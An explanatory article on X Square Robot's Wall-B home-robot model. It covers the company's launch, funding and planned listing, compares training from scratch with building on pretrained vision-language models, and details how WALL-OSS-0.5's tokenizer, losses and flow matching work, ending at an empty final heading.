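# Wall-B, X Square Robot's AI model for home robots

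## The launch and the company

Wall-B is an artificial intelligence model for robots that do housework. X Square Robot, a startup in the southern Chinese city of Shenzhen, unveiled it in Beijing on 21 April 2026 and said that robots running it would enter ordinary homes within 35 days. Wall-B is a form of embodied AI, meaning AI that controls a physical body such as a robot. X Square calls it a foundation model, which is a large model that learns from broad data and can then be used for many tasks. Wall-B is only software, but the company also builds robots under the name Quanta.

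Homes are hard for robots because so little in them repeats. At the launch, Wang Qian, the company's founder and chief executive, said that a factory robot performs one action 10,000 times, while a home robot may need 10,000 different actions, each in a different context, according to a press release from X Square Robot (2026). Much of the industry expects robots to be years away from useful work in homes, so Caixin's *X Square Robot Raises New Funds, Targets Home Trials by May* (2026) described the schedule as aggressive.

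### The event in Beijing

X Square gave the launch the slogan "Born to Bot, Bot to Family". During his talk, Wang dropped a ball of paper on the stage. A white robot with wheels and two arms rolled on, holding a waste bin with one arm, and picked up the paper with the other. Zhao (赵, 2026) described the scene in *对话自变量CEO王潜*, a report and interview for the Chinese news site Phoenix. Elsewhere at the event, a robot arranged flowers in a vase. Stems shift when a gripper touches them, and they hide one another from the camera. X Square said the robot adjusted its grip and motion as this happened, without following a path programmed in advance.

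The robots worked slowly, according to Reuters' *Chinese Robot Startup Tackles Complexities of Household Chores* (2026). The event was modest for an industry better known for acrobatics, and it was also an easy test. X Square's release includes no success rates, so the demonstrations are evidence that the robot can do these things, but not that it does them reliably.

Chinese humanoid robots had just run a half-marathon faster than people can, and Wang explained why picking up litter still counts as progress by comparison. "The hardware is largely there," he said. "But the brain hasn't caught up." X Square Robot's main product is the brain, so the company benefits from this view. In the longer version that Zhao recorded, Wang listed legs, dexterous hands and force-controlled joints among the parts that already work well, and compared a robot without a good model to a body with handsome muscles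 and nothing else.

The first robots were due in homes on 25 May, the thirty-fifth day counting the launch as the first. Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 22)* (2026) reported that X Square was recruiting households and described the deployment as an experimental phase. But when a reporter asked Wang after the event whether the May deployment would be a commercial service and not an experiment, he said yes, and that anyone could order the paid service through the app of 58 Daojia, the home-services business of the Chinese listings company 58.com. He may have had another programme in mind. By June, in a release that AAP carried, X Square was distinguishing its bookable cleaning service from a scheme, begun in May, in which a robot stays in a family's home for up to a month. The April statements are much less clear about this distinction, and a promise that robots would "enter homes" could mean either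 a trial with volunteers or a product on sale.

Wang hoped the robots would handle most of the housework from their first day in a home, and said that in theory they should manage anything within their physical reach. He set no target for the number of homes. He saw a very large market, estimating that household labour amounts to roughly 20% of GDP.

Wang also acknowledged that a robot might put slippers in the kitchen or stop halfway through wiping a table to "think". When a robot malfunctions or cannot finish a task, an X Square employee takes over remotely. To reduce such errors, Wang wants robots to spend more time working in homes, where they produce data for training the next version of the model.

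### X Square Robot

Wang Qian was born in 1988, took his bachelor's and master's degrees at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and did a doctorate at the University of Southern California on robot learning and human-robot interaction. He then left research and set up a quantitative fund in the United States that used AI to trade. This account of his career comes from *还没大规模赚钱，估值先上200亿，自变量为何急着秘密上市？* (2026), a critical article on the company's finances in Phoenix (凤凰网). The article also makes the often-repeated claim that Wang was among the first researchers to build an attention mechanism into a neural network, at about the same time as Google, but it names no paper to support this. Attention lets a network weigh which parts of its input matter most for each part of its output, and today's large language models depend on it.

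Pandaily quotes Wang Qian as saying of his time at the fund, "I kept thinking: I should have stayed in robotics." He closed the fund in 2023, returned to China, and founded X Square in Shenzhen that December. The company's Chinese name, Zibianliang, means "independent variable". His co-founder and chief technology officer, Wang Hao, has a doctorate in computational physics from Peking University and previously led the algorithm team for Fengshenbang, a family of large open models, at the Chinese research institute IDEA. About two-thirds of the company's budget went to model development and related work, KrASIA reported in an interview with Wang Qian from before the launch.

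X Square has several models with similar names, and a result for one does not necessarily apply to another. A January 2026 company release, published by AAP as *X Square Robot Secures $140 Million in Series A++ Funding*, described the first, WALL-A, as a combination of a model that turns images and instructions into movements and a world model, which predicts how a scene will change. A related model, WALL-AS, ran the cleaning robots that X Square sent into homes with 58.com before the Wall-B launch, according to Gasgoo's *X Square Robot Launches First World Unified Model*. Customers who booked a robot cleaner in March were therefore not using Wall-B. In May, a month after the Wall-B launch, the company released WALL-OSS-0.5, an open model that outside researchers can run themselves.

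The robots are the Quanta X1 Pro and the Quanta X2, which some English-language reports call Quantum 1 and Quantum 2. Both combine a mobile body with arms that handle objects, and X Square designs the five-fingered hands, joint modules and small motor drives itself, according to the columnist Zhige Jianwen (止戈见闻) in *自变量机器人入局家务，家用具身智能迎来破晓时刻？*. The company planned a third generation for the last quarter of 2026.

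X Square also intends Wall-B for uses outside the home. At the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August, it ran the model on several types of robot. Two wheeled humanoids took spoken commands in a home setting, while another demonstration extended a livestream of parcel sorting to five hours, as X Square Robot (2026) announced. In the first such livestream, on 12 August at a Shenzhen warehouse of the courier SF Express, X Square's robot sorted 1,816 parcels in an hour, a widely reported result about 45% above the 1,248 an hour of the American company Figure AI. Phoenix relayed a video blogger's objection that Figure's rate was an average over 200 hours, with several full-size humanoids taking turns, whereas X Square's came from a single hour with two fixed arms and simple grippers. The objection is fair, because a one-hour run reveals little about breakdowns and drift, and a fixed pair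 of arms does not have to balance or walk.

### Investors and the planned listing

By Phoenix's count, more than 30 institutions have invested over 5 billion yuan in X Square in two and a half years. Four of China's biggest internet companies each led or jointly led a funding round.

| Date | Round | Lead investors | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Series A | Meituan | Several hundred million yuan |
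| September 2025 | Series A+ | Alibaba Cloud and the investment firm Guoke | Nearly 1 billion yuan |
| January 2026 | Series A++ | ByteDance and HongShan (formerly Sequoia China) | 1 billion yuan |
| April 2026 | Series B | Xiaomi and HongShan | Nearly 2 billion yuan |

Wang announced the Series B at the Wall-B launch, according to China Daily's *X Square Robot raises series B financing* (2026). Three more rounds closed by the end of June. Over those roughly two months, the company's valuation rose from 10 billion yuan to more than 20 billion, TMTPost (钛媒体) reported in *独家｜自变量已秘密递表，第三代机器人将在Q4面市*. X Square gave the higher figure, about $2.9 billion, to the financial magazine Caixin for *Chinese Startup X Square Robot Hits 20 Billion Yuan Valuation* (2026).

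Those investors were paying for X Square's future potential. In September, Phoenix wrote that the company had not reached volume production or sales on any scale. By comparison, Unitree, a Chinese maker of humanoid robots, sold more than 5,500 of them in 2025 and took in nearly 1.7 billion yuan. Wang had told reporters in April that his shareholders did not require short-term returns and that the robot industry had, if anything, too little funding. The backing of Alibaba and ByteDance is decent evidence that people who know AI expect a lot from X Square's models, but it is poor evidence of how well a robot can do household chores.

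X Square may next raise money through a stock market listing. The *South China Morning Post* reported on 5 August, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the company had applied confidentially to list in Hong Kong, and TMTPost published its own report a day later. X Square had not responded publicly by 12 August, according to Gasgoo's *X Square Robot Reportedly Files Confidentially for a Hong Kong IPO* (2026). Phoenix's coverage on 8 September still gave no listing date or offer size. A confidential application keeps the draft prospectus out of public view, including the accounts that would show what customers pay for.

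### How a robot model turns an instruction into movement

When someone tells a robot to put the slippers away, the model that controls it receives the instruction, the latest pictures from the robot's cameras and, usually, the positions of its arms and fingers. The model outputs a list of numbers, each a target for one joint, wheel or finger at one instant. It produces a short run of these targets at once, often about a second's worth, which engineers call an action chunk. A robot with 20 joints that takes 30 commands a second needs 600 numbers for each second. The robot carries out the movement, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle repeats, perhaps dozens of times before the slippers are on the rack.

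The chore calls for two different abilities. The robot has to grip something soft and flat that may lie half under a sofa, and it has to take the slippers to the right place, which requires knowing what slippers are and where the family keeps them. In Wang's example, the slippers ended up in the kitchen, which was the wrong place, though the robot had presumably gripped them without trouble.

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text. It learns many facts from the internet about where slippers belong. Shown a photograph of a hallway and asked where the slippers go, it will probably answer that they go on the rack by the door, but it can't put them there. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction and produces the robot's movements. Engineers usually start with a trained VLM, add a component that produces movements, and train the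 combined model on recordings of robots at work. They hope the combined model will use what the VLM learned about slippers when it moves the robot's arm.

Pretraining is the first, broad stage of training. A VLM is pretrained on huge collections of images and text, mostly from the web. A robot model also needs recordings that pair what the cameras saw with how the robot moved, and the web has very few of those. Companies have to make them, often by teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely while a computer records every movement. This is slow and expensive. X Square began building its own data-collection plant in early 2024, within months of its founding, and Wang Qian counts the plant among the company's significant capital costs.

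Fine-tuning is the later, smaller training for a particular task or robot. An engineer might record a robot putting slippers on a rack a hundred times, then train the model a little further on those recordings. That can work very well for that rack, but the next chore may need another hundred recordings. Phoenix argued that if every new site requires new data and fine-tuning, X Square is a contractor that sells projects one at a time, and a valuation of 20 billion yuan makes little sense.

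No company can record every chore in every home, which is why there is interest in zero-shot performance, where a robot attempts a task without any training specific to that task. A zero-shot test may involve a familiar chore in an unfamiliar hallway, or a chore that the robot's training never included. At the launch, Wang Qian spoke of robots executing new, untrained actions. Wang Hao, talking to reporters afterwards, described a narrower ability to handle the same type of task in different homes, and warned that anyone who measured the robots against a person would be disappointed. In the same interview, a reporter said that some in the industry treat 10,000 recordings as the threshold for zero-shot performance, and asked how many X Square had. Wang Hao gave no number, and said the company judges its home data by the variety, length and complexity of the tasks.

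Wang Qian said that most of the industry builds on an existing VLM or video-generation model, and that neither was designed for physical contact with the world. X Square says it instead trained Wall-B from scratch, combining vision, language, action and physical prediction in one network, an architecture it calls the World Unified Model (WUM). "From scratch" here means that pretraining started with an untrained network, whereas the usual VLA starts with one already trained on web data to recognize objects such as slippers.

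## The case for training one network from the start

X Square's argument for its World Unified Model starts with a criticism of robots that use separate parts to recognize objects, interpret instructions and move the arm. Wang Hao, the chief technology officer, argued at the launch that each handover between these parts loses information, so the arm receives only a vague summary of the detailed picture from the cameras. The World Unified Model is meant to remove those handovers. Qing Shan (青山, 2026) gives the fullest account of Wang Hao's argument in *直面家庭场景考题,自变量发布新一代自研具身智能基础模型WALL-B*, a report for the Chinese news site Huanqiu.

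The complaint about summaries is valid, but only up to a point. When a robot has to pick up a mug of tea, the vision part might pass on only a label and a position, such as "mug, 40 centimetres ahead", which is enough for most mugs. The camera also recorded that the tea is near the brim and the handle is wet, but the part that controls the arm can't recover either fact from that summary. The data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory, states this limit precisely. If the movement A depends on the image X only through a summary Z, then I(X; A) ≤ I(X; Z), where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The arm's movements therefore can't reflect more about the image than the summary contains, however good the controller is.

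Any robot has to discard nearly all the information its camera records. An image holds millions of numbers, and a second of movement may need only 600, so the network must keep the details the arm needs. Engineers who train the vision part separately reward it for correct labels, and a wet mug has the same label as a dry one. When the whole network trains together, an error in the movement produces a correction that travels back through every layer, including those that process the image. If wetness affects the grip, those layers can learn to keep that detail. Engineers call this end-to-end training, and it is X Square's best argument for training one network from the start.

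The columnist Zhige Jianwen also argues that in a chain of separate parts, a misjudgement by the vision part makes the arm fail too. Joint training only partly solves this. A single network can also mistake a glass door for an opening, but its later layers have trained alongside the mistakes its earlier layers tend to make.

Joint training could begin after a network has learned from the web, so X Square's case for starting it on the first day also depends on the premise that early training fixes habits which later training can't fully undo. Ifanr's (爱范儿) *自变量发布 WALL-API-1.0，主流榜单超越 Astra，扛起具身智能「预训练」的大旗* (2026) gives this reasoning for WALL-OSS-1.0, a model that X Square released in November. By the time a VLM is trained on robot recordings, it has largely settled how it represents the world. It can recognize a cup and follow a request to pick it up without having learned how to touch the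 side of the cup, how hard to squeeze, or what to do after a failed grasp. *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) describes a different risk, that robot recordings are so unlike web data that training on them may damage the reasoning a VLM already has. Learning from both kinds of data at once might avoid both problems.

This premise needs experimental evidence more than the others do. Later training changes a network, but nobody can work out from first principles how much of the early training's effect remains. A fair test would train two networks of the same size on the same data, one on all of it jointly from the start and the other on the web data first, then compare them on chores in unfamiliar homes. No such comparison for Wall-B seems to be public.

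X Square has released results for WALL-OSS-1.0, a model pretrained partly on recordings of movement, according to ITBear科技资讯's *动作数据提前进入预训练，自变量推出WALL-OSS-1.0* (2026). A longer ITBear article two days later gave a zero-shot success rate of 55.1% on tasks that the evaluators chose freely, and a score 52.5% above the company's previous open model on 15 tabletop tasks. The results are respectable, but X Square also used more recordings and a new way of encoding movements, so the results don't isolate the effect of introducing movement data early.

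Another of the company's experiments suggests that recordings of movement can at least support large-scale training. X Square trained networks with 10 million to 1 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to predict sequences of movement. ITBear reported that the prediction error kept falling along a steady curve as the company increased computing power more than 10,000-fold. Language models show the same pattern, which is why companies kept making them bigger. But predicting recorded movements more accurately does not guarantee that a robot will finish more chores.

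### Apple's chips and human infants

Wang Hao compared VLAs to Mac computers before Apple's M1 chip. He said the main processor and the graphics processor in those machines kept their data apart, and moving data between them caused delay and loss. Apple then gave both processors one pool of memory, and performance rose sharply. The comparison is fair with regard to delay, because a robot whose parts wait for one another reacts too late to catch a slipping glass.

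The M1 comparison is misleading about loss, which was central to Wang Hao's argument. Copying a photograph from one computer memory to another takes time and energy but loses no detail. A robot's vision component loses detail because it compresses the image, and it would do so even if every component ran on the same chip. The M1 also still has separate processors for different kinds of work, which share access to the data. The nearest equivalent in robotics is a VLA whose movement component directly reads the internal state of its language component, a design Wang Hao was arguing against.

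He also drew a comparison with babies. "Human infants do not learn to see, move and communicate in isolated stages," he said in X Square Robot's launch release, adding that they combine perception and action with constant feedback from the physical world. A baby who bats at a toy is learning about sight and movement together. The comparison also suggests a criticism of VLAs, which learn to describe cups long before they control a hand, whereas a child handles cups for months before naming one.

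But evolution gives an infant reflexes and a brain with much of its structure already in place, so in that respect a baby looks more like a pretrained model than an untrained network. Infants also choose what to touch and find out at once what happens. A network pretrained on recordings gets no such feedback, because it can only predict what somebody else's hand did. X Square hopes that work in homes will supply the feedback, and claims that Wall-B updates itself after a success, but both come after pretraining.

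### Sight, sound, language, touch and movement

X Square says this way of training gives Wall-B several abilities, the first of which it calls native multimodality. According to Qing Shan, Wall-B learned from images, sound, language, touch and movement from the first day, with labels that lined up in time. In this kind of training, engineers convert all the data into lists of numbers in a common form, and one network learns to predict some of them from the rest. It might predict the next movement from an image and a spoken request, or the pressure on the fingertips from a movement. Gasgoo likened the alternative to a single network to a game of telephone, and described a robot that adjusts its grip the moment it senses an object's weight.

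Most VLAs don't use touch, and the web contains almost no recordings of it, so X Square has to make its own. Zhige Jianwen described operators who wear exoskeletons or use tabletop control rigs while equipment records the forces they feel.

A network trained on touch data may not use it. If the camera image predicts the right movement nearly as well, training may leave touch with almost no influence. An experimenter could test this by having a robot lift identical-looking milk cartons, some full and some empty, first with its touch sensors on and then with them off. If the robot drops or crushes as many cartons either way, touch contributes nothing to that task.

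Reaction speed needs a separate test, such as pouring water into a cup the robot is holding and timing how long it takes to tighten its grip. A robot that finishes each action chunk before checking its sensors again would react too late. Ifanr reported X Square's claim that WALL-OSS-1.0 computes a new chunk in under 60 milliseconds, while the previous one is still running. No equivalent figure is known for Wall-B.

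### A sense of its own body

X Square also says that Wall-B has a built-in sense of the robot's height, width and reach. The robot can supposedly judge whether it will fit through a gap or can reach an object without constantly watching its whole body or relying on many external sensors. Wang Hao said that even many animals lack this ability.

In machine-learning terms, the claim is that the network's parameters encode the robot's dimensions. This is plausible because if every recording comes from a robot with arms 70 centimetres long, none shows it grasping a cup two metres away without moving closer, and the network will learn not to try. Conventional robots get the same result by calculating their reach exactly from a file of measurements and readings from sensors in the joints.

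Adapting to a body that changes would be more impressive. X Square has run Wall-B on several types of robot, and one fixed set of dimensions can't be right for all of them. The network may receive a signal that identifies the robot, or it may infer the body's size from how the body moves. An experimenter could test this by strapping a wide tray to the robot, without retraining the model, and sending it towards gaps of different widths. If the network had only learned the robot's usual width, the robot would drive the tray into the sides of gaps that were too narrow. If the network could infer the robot's current size, the robot would stop at those gaps, perhaps after a bump or two. This ability matters in a home because carrying something like a laundry basket makes the robot wider.

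### Gravity, friction and the plate

X Square's boldest claim is that Wall-B can predict the effects of gravity, inertia, friction and speed. In Wang Hao's example, a plate sits half off the edge of a table. Wall-B has never encountered that scene but infers that the plate will fall and break, and the robot acts to prevent it. According to Yu's *X Square Robot's new model tackles home-based robot challenges*, the company compares this to catching a ball, where the brain predicts the ball's path as soon as someone throws it.

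Such a network learns to predict what the cameras and other sensors will register after a given movement, and training penalizes its errors. Objects fall in the recordings, so the network makes better predictions if it captures how they fall. Engineers therefore don't have to write in an equation for gravity. This is what X Square means when it says that physical prediction "emerges" from joint training.

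A uniform round plate tips when its centre passes the edge of the table, so a plate exactly half off the table is on the boundary between staying and falling. Many VLMs would probably warn that a plate photographed in this position might fall, because the web has many warnings about plates near edges. A correct warning, or even a robot that pushes the plate back, therefore does not show that the model predicts anything about gravity.

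A better test would vary the physics and keep the picture nearly the same. The experimenter could slide the plate out by a third, then by slightly less than half, then by slightly more, and put heavy food on the inner or outer side. A model that had learned how plates balance would change its prediction at the point where the plate tips, while one that had learned only that edges are dangerous would give the same warning every time. The experimenter should also keep the plate's starting position the same and vary the planned movement. The model should predict different results for pushing the plate inwards and pushing it outwards.

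X Square has tested another of its models in roughly this way. WALL-SS, released in August, predicts video of what will happen when a robot makes a given movement. Zhao Wenqi (赵雯琪, 2026) reports in *自变量发布 WALL-SS 自回归世界模型* that it scored 0.29 for following the movement, while every other model in the comparison scored zero. Ifanr explained how such models can go wrong. Most training recordings show successes, so a model that has repeatedly seen closing grippers lift objects may predict a lift even when the gripper misses. X Square's paper *WALL-SS* (2026) describes adding failures and recoveries to the training data for this reason. It is unknown whether Wall-B's recordings include enough failures.

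Wang Hao also argued that physical prediction lets Wall-B enter a home it has never visited without new training, because gravity works the same way in every home. But the weight of a closed carton and the slipperiness of a floor vary, and a camera often can't reveal them. Many differences between homes also have nothing to do with physics, such as where people keep their slippers. A robot could predict perfectly how a slipper will slide and land without knowing where to put it.

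### The contrast with VLAs

Wang Hao described VLAs as separate vision, language and action modules that pass data back and forth. That fairly describes some robots, including two-layer systems in which one model plans and sends a short instruction, such as "pick up the cup", to another that moves the arm. Many VLAs work differently. As *VLMs are Native Action Models* explains, one family produces movements as tokens, just as it produces words. A single network then turns images into movements, with no handover to a separate module. Other VLAs add a movement component, but it reads the network's internal numbers, often thousands for each patch of the image, and engineers can train the whole model end to end.

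X Square was building unified models long before Wall-B. In KrASIA's *A PR stunt*, a 2025 interview, Wang Qian said the company had tried both a two-layer system and a single model, and found that the single model had a higher performance ceiling. He also said that X Square's models had been "any-to-any" since late 2024, meaning they took in several kinds of data and produced language, images and movements. In September 2025, X Square published *Igniting VLMs toward the Embodied Space*, about a model built from a VLM. The paper describes reasoning, planning and movement "within a single differentiable framework", which means that corrections during training can reach every part of it.

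Wall-B's main novelty is its starting point, an untrained network that learns everything at once. Using one network, training it end to end and producing several kinds of output are not new, and neither is combining prediction and movement in the same network. *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, treats systems that combine the two as an established group called world action models. Including touch and sound from the start of training would be less common.

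X Square hasn't said whether it included text and images from the web in Wall-B's training. It probably did, because a robot that follows ordinary spoken requests needs a wide knowledge of language, and recordings of chores contain too little of it. If so, Wall-B and a VLA may learn from much the same material, and the difference is the order in which they learn it. The order could matter a great deal, for the reasons Ifanr gave, but it is a smaller change than the architectural revolution Wang Hao announced.

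X Square's other recent work also fits poorly with that announcement. Its report *WALL WM* (2026), dated six weeks after the launch, credits recent progress in the field largely to what robot models inherit from pretrained ones. WALL-OSS-1.0 uses robot data early in training, but it too seems to have started from a pretrained model. ITBear reported that it scored 79.2% on a set of vision and language tests, compared with 79.4% for a "base model" whose general abilities the team wanted to keep. According to Yicai's (第一财经) *自变量发布新一代具身基础模型WALL-OSS-1.0* (2026), X Square then added a dedicated module for generating movements. This doesn't show how X Square built Wall-B, but it suggests that the company still saw a use for pretrained models and specialized parts seven months after the launch.

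### What X Square has published about Wall-B

Nobody can tell from watching a robot arrange flowers whether its model started untrained or as a VLM. Only documents or outside tests could show that, and very few of either exist for Wall-B.

The launch release names the architecture, lists what the network learns and describes the data as coming from "real, non-staged home environments", but does not give the number of homes, hours or recordings. X Square was due to present more details at a conference in Shenzhen on 27 April, six days after the launch, but no account of them has surfaced. On 25 November, X Square's English-language research page listed nine projects, but not Wall-B. The page also left out WALL-OSS-1.0, which had come out two days earlier, so a missing entry proves little. The company's Chinese-language pages may have more information.

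X Square Robot has been much more open about its other models. For example, it published the *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* (2026) and posted that model's weights, or trained parameters, on the sharing site Hugging Face.

| | Wall-B | Other X Square models |
|---|---|---|
| Technical report | None found | WALL-OSS-0.5, WALL-WM and WALL-SS |
| Number of parameters | None found | 4 billion and 2 billion for the two small versions of WALL-OSS-1.0 |
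| Amount of training data | None found | Several hundred thousand hours of movement for WALL-OSS-1.0 |
| Benchmark score | None found | 42.59 on RoboDojo, a simulated test, for the 4-billion version of WALL-OSS-1.0 |
| Downloadable weights | None found | WALL-OSS-0.5 |

Companies often keep their best models secret for commercial reasons, and X Square may be doing the same. It could still publish test results without revealing the model. A success rate over a few hundred unassisted chores in unfamiliar homes would help a buyer judge the robot. To support the argument for joint training, X Square would also need to publish a comparison with a VLA trained on the same data.

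## The case for building on pretrained models

The opposing case is that robot recordings are too scarce to teach a model everything, so developers should start from a VLM. X Square itself made this argument seven months before the Wall-B launch. *Igniting VLMs toward the Embodied Space*, which introduced the company's first open model, WALL-OSS, said robot data was so scarce and inconsistent that models trained from scratch struggled to generalize. X Square therefore built WALL-OSS on an existing VLM.

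Robot datasets have grown since, but they are still small. WALL-OSS was trained on more than 10,000 hours of material, or about 14 months of playback. *From Foundation to Application* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer VLA from the robotics company Robbyant that was trained on about 60,000 hours, including 10,000 hours of first-person video. That is nearly seven years of footage, and it still leaves out most of what people talk about at home. If a robot model inherits general knowledge from a VLM, its makers can use their expensive recordings to teach it movement.

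### Physical Intelligence and Google DeepMind

The American company Physical Intelligence has built a series of VLAs this way. π0.5, from April 2025, breaks a request such as "clean the kitchen" into smaller steps before the robot moves. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor, which combines Gemma 3, a Google VLM with 4 billion parameters, with an added network of 860 million parameters that generates the movements.

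π0.7 also learned from failed and clumsy attempts, which engineers usually throw away. Each recording came with notes on its speed, its quality and any mistakes, so the model could learn what a bad attempt looks like without copying it. When the robot works, engineers put the highest quality score and "no mistakes" in its instructions. In a test on folding laundry, adding poorer recordings could make a model without these notes worse, while the model with notes kept improving.

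π0.7's most impressive result was folding shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms. It succeeded in 80% of attempts, even though Physical Intelligence had recordings only of smaller robots folding laundry. Ten experienced human operators, who had also never folded a shirt with those arms, succeeded in 80.6%. More generally, Ai and colleagues report success rates that often exceed 90% on familiar tasks and range from 60% to 80% on unfamiliar ones. They admit that their data is now so varied that they can't always tell whether a task is new to the model.

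People can also teach π0.7 by talking to it. In one experiment, a person guided a robot through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, with instructions such as "open the air fryer". Engineers then trained a planner on those instructions, without recording new arm movements, which let the robot do the whole task by itself about as well as with the person's guidance. Teaching this way depends on the model's ability to interpret ordinary language, which a VLM is supposed to provide.

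Another Physical Intelligence experiment comes closer to testing what web knowledge adds. The company had recordings of robots moving food from a fridge to a microwave, but none of robots moving it back. When asked to move food from the microwave to the fridge, π0.7 needed help from a separate image model, which generated an image of how the scene should look a few seconds later. The image model had trained on many web images, so it could show the food back in the fridge. This is good evidence that web training can help a robot do something its recordings don't show. But the image model had also trained on robot recordings and adds 14 billion parameters, so web knowledge may not fully explain the result.

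In October, Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to outside developers, who upload recordings of their own robots and fine-tune a model on the company's computers. The company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a robot that learned to smooth the rough edges of metal spacers after its makers had worked with the service for four days. Starting from a pretrained model reduces the work of teaching a new task, but developers still have to collect recordings and study failures for each application.

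Google DeepMind builds its robot models on Gemini, its family of general AI models. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a Gemini-based model that reasons about objects, space and the steps of a task, paired with a VLA that produces the movements. Google released Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. Parada (2026) says in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that the model can control a humanoid's whole body and coordinate several robots. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* that its dexterity still lagged.

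Version 2.5 followed on 10 November. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) calls it Google's most capable VLA and emphasizes dexterity, reliability and safety. InfoQ's *DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 Aims to Make Robots Safer, More Dexterous* (2026) adds faster learning. Three releases in little more than a year show that Google is committed to the approach, but that is much weaker evidence than a controlled test.

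### How WALL-OSS-0.5 works

X Square criticized VLAs at the Wall-B launch in April, but in May it released a VLA of its own, WALL-OSS-0.5. The model starts from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Alibaba's VLM with 3 billion parameters. The *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* explains how X Square turned that VLM into a robot model with more than 4 billion parameters.

Every layer of the network contains two sets of parameters, called experts. The vision-language expert comes from Qwen and processes the camera images, the instruction and the current position of the robot's arms. The action expert is new and computes the movement. The two experts share attention, so when a robot is asked to put a spoon in a bowl, the action expert can use the vision-language expert's information about the part of the image that contains the spoon while it computes the gripper's path. This avoids the kind of handover that Wang Hao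 criticized.

The model outputs an action chunk one second long, with 26 numbers for each instant. Each arm uses ten: three for the hand's position, six for its orientation and one for how far the gripper opens. The other six control the wheels, the height of the body and the head.

#### Action tokens

Qwen learned by predicting tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Movements don't come from a fixed list, because a hand can move 37 centimetres, 37.2 centimetres or any distance in between. X Square therefore trained a tokenizer, a small network that turns a stretch of movement into a few codes. Qwen can learn to predict these codes in the same way as words.

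The tokenizer describes a movement roughly and then corrects the description. To express 37.2 centimetres, it might combine "40" from one list, "minus 3" from the next and "plus 0.2" from a third. The real lists work the same way but contain patterns for whole stretches of movement. Engineers call this residual vector quantization, because each list encodes the residual, or error, left by the previous one.

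π0.5 uses a tokenizer called FAST, which compresses movements by fixed mathematical rules, much as the JPEG format compresses photographs. X Square's tokenizer also learned to match its codes to what the cameras see and to predict the next image, so that a code reflects the purpose of a movement as well as its shape. Kang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *X-Tokenizer*, describe a closely related design from X Square and two universities. There, the first code captures a broad intention, such as moving towards a cup, and later codes add the details. It scored 69.25 on long tasks, compared with 61.0 for FAST.

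X Square trained two versions of WALL-OSS-0.5 that differed only in the tokenizer. Average progress on four real-robot tasks was 29.3% with FAST and 48.1% with the new tokenizer. The tokenizer's codes matter only during training, when learning to predict them changes the vision-language expert. When the robot works, the action expert produces its movements directly, without the codes.

#### Three losses

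A loss is a number that measures a network's errors, and training adjusts the parameters to make it smaller. WALL-OSS-0.5 adds up three of them:

L = L_flow + 0.01 · L_action + 0.01 · L_text

L_text measures errors in answering questions about images, and training on it is meant to preserve what Qwen learned from the web. L_action measures errors in predicting the action tokens. L_flow measures errors in the movements the action expert generates. L_text and L_action are roughly a hundred times larger than L_flow, so X Square multiplies them by 0.01 to keep them from outweighing it.

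X Square also measured how much each loss changed the vision-language expert. After the early stage of training, L_flow accounted for only about 5% of the change, and the two token losses, L_action and L_text, accounted for nearly all the rest. Qwen was pretrained to predict tokens, so a wrong token produces a strong correction in a form that suits the network. The corrections from L_action also pointed in a similar direction to those from L_flow, so learning the codes prepared the vision-language expert to guide real movements. The corrections from L_text were nearly independent of both.

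Physical Intelligence handles L_flow differently in π0.7, using errors in the generated movements to train only the movement network. The VLM learns about movement from action tokens alone. X Square compared this approach with its own on five real-robot tasks, after 70,000 training steps.

| Training method | Average task progress |
|---|---|
| All three losses correct the vision-language expert | 57.0% |
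| L_flow corrects it only in the later part of training | 49.6% |
| No action tokens | 36.6% |
| L_flow never corrects it | 31.9% |

These results strongly favour X Square's method, at least for its own model. It is odd that blocking a source of only 5% of the change lowers the score by 25 points. The company attributes the drop to the action expert learning too little, and the expert's higher final error supports this. But π0.7 folds shirts very well with L_flow blocked, so the drop probably depends on other design choices or on the length of training.

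#### From noise to a movement

The action expert learns by flow matching, which trains a network to turn random noise into a valid output. This suits robots because a task often has several good solutions. For example, a gripper can go around a mug on the left or the right. A network trained to predict a single best path might average the two and hit the mug. Flow matching can produce different working paths from different starting noise.

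For each training example, the computer takes a correct action A from a recording, draws some random noise ε, and mixes them:

A^τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε

The τ in A^τ is a label and not a power. When τ is 0 the mixture is pure noise, and when τ is 1 it is the correct action. The network sees the mixture and predicts a velocity f, which should equal A − ε, the change that leads from the noise to the action. X Square then uses the prediction to recover the action:

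Â = A^τ + (1 − τ) · f(A^τ, τ)

Suppose the correct action is to move the hand forward by 0.10 metres, the noise is 0.50, and τ is 0.25. The mixture is 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.40. The correct velocity is 0.10 − 0.50 = −0.40, but the network predicts −0.30. The recovered action is 0.40 + 0.75 × (−0.30) = 0.175, so the hand would go 0.075 metres too far.

Ordinary flow matching penalizes the error in the velocity, which is 0.10 here. X Square penalizes the error in the recovered action, which is 0.075. The difference grows as the noise shrinks. At τ = 0.90, the same velocity error would shift the recovered action by only 0.01. Because the loss squares the errors, the penalty would be a hundredth of the ordinary one. Training therefore gives more weight to very noisy mixtures, where the network has to predict the overall shape of the movement, than to nearly clean ones, where only small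 adjustments remain.

X Square tested this change in LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks. The best average success rate was 96.5% with the new loss and 90.3% with the ordinary one. That is a useful gain, though a simulation can't reproduce the way real objects slip and jam.

When the robot works, the model starts from pure noise and turns it into an action in ten steps. In the example, a perfect network would lower the value by 0.04 at each step, from 0.50 to 0.46 and so on, reaching 0.10 after the tenth. X Square's software can run this whole process about 15 times a second on a single high-end graphics card, using three camera images.

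### Seventeen tasks without fine-tuning

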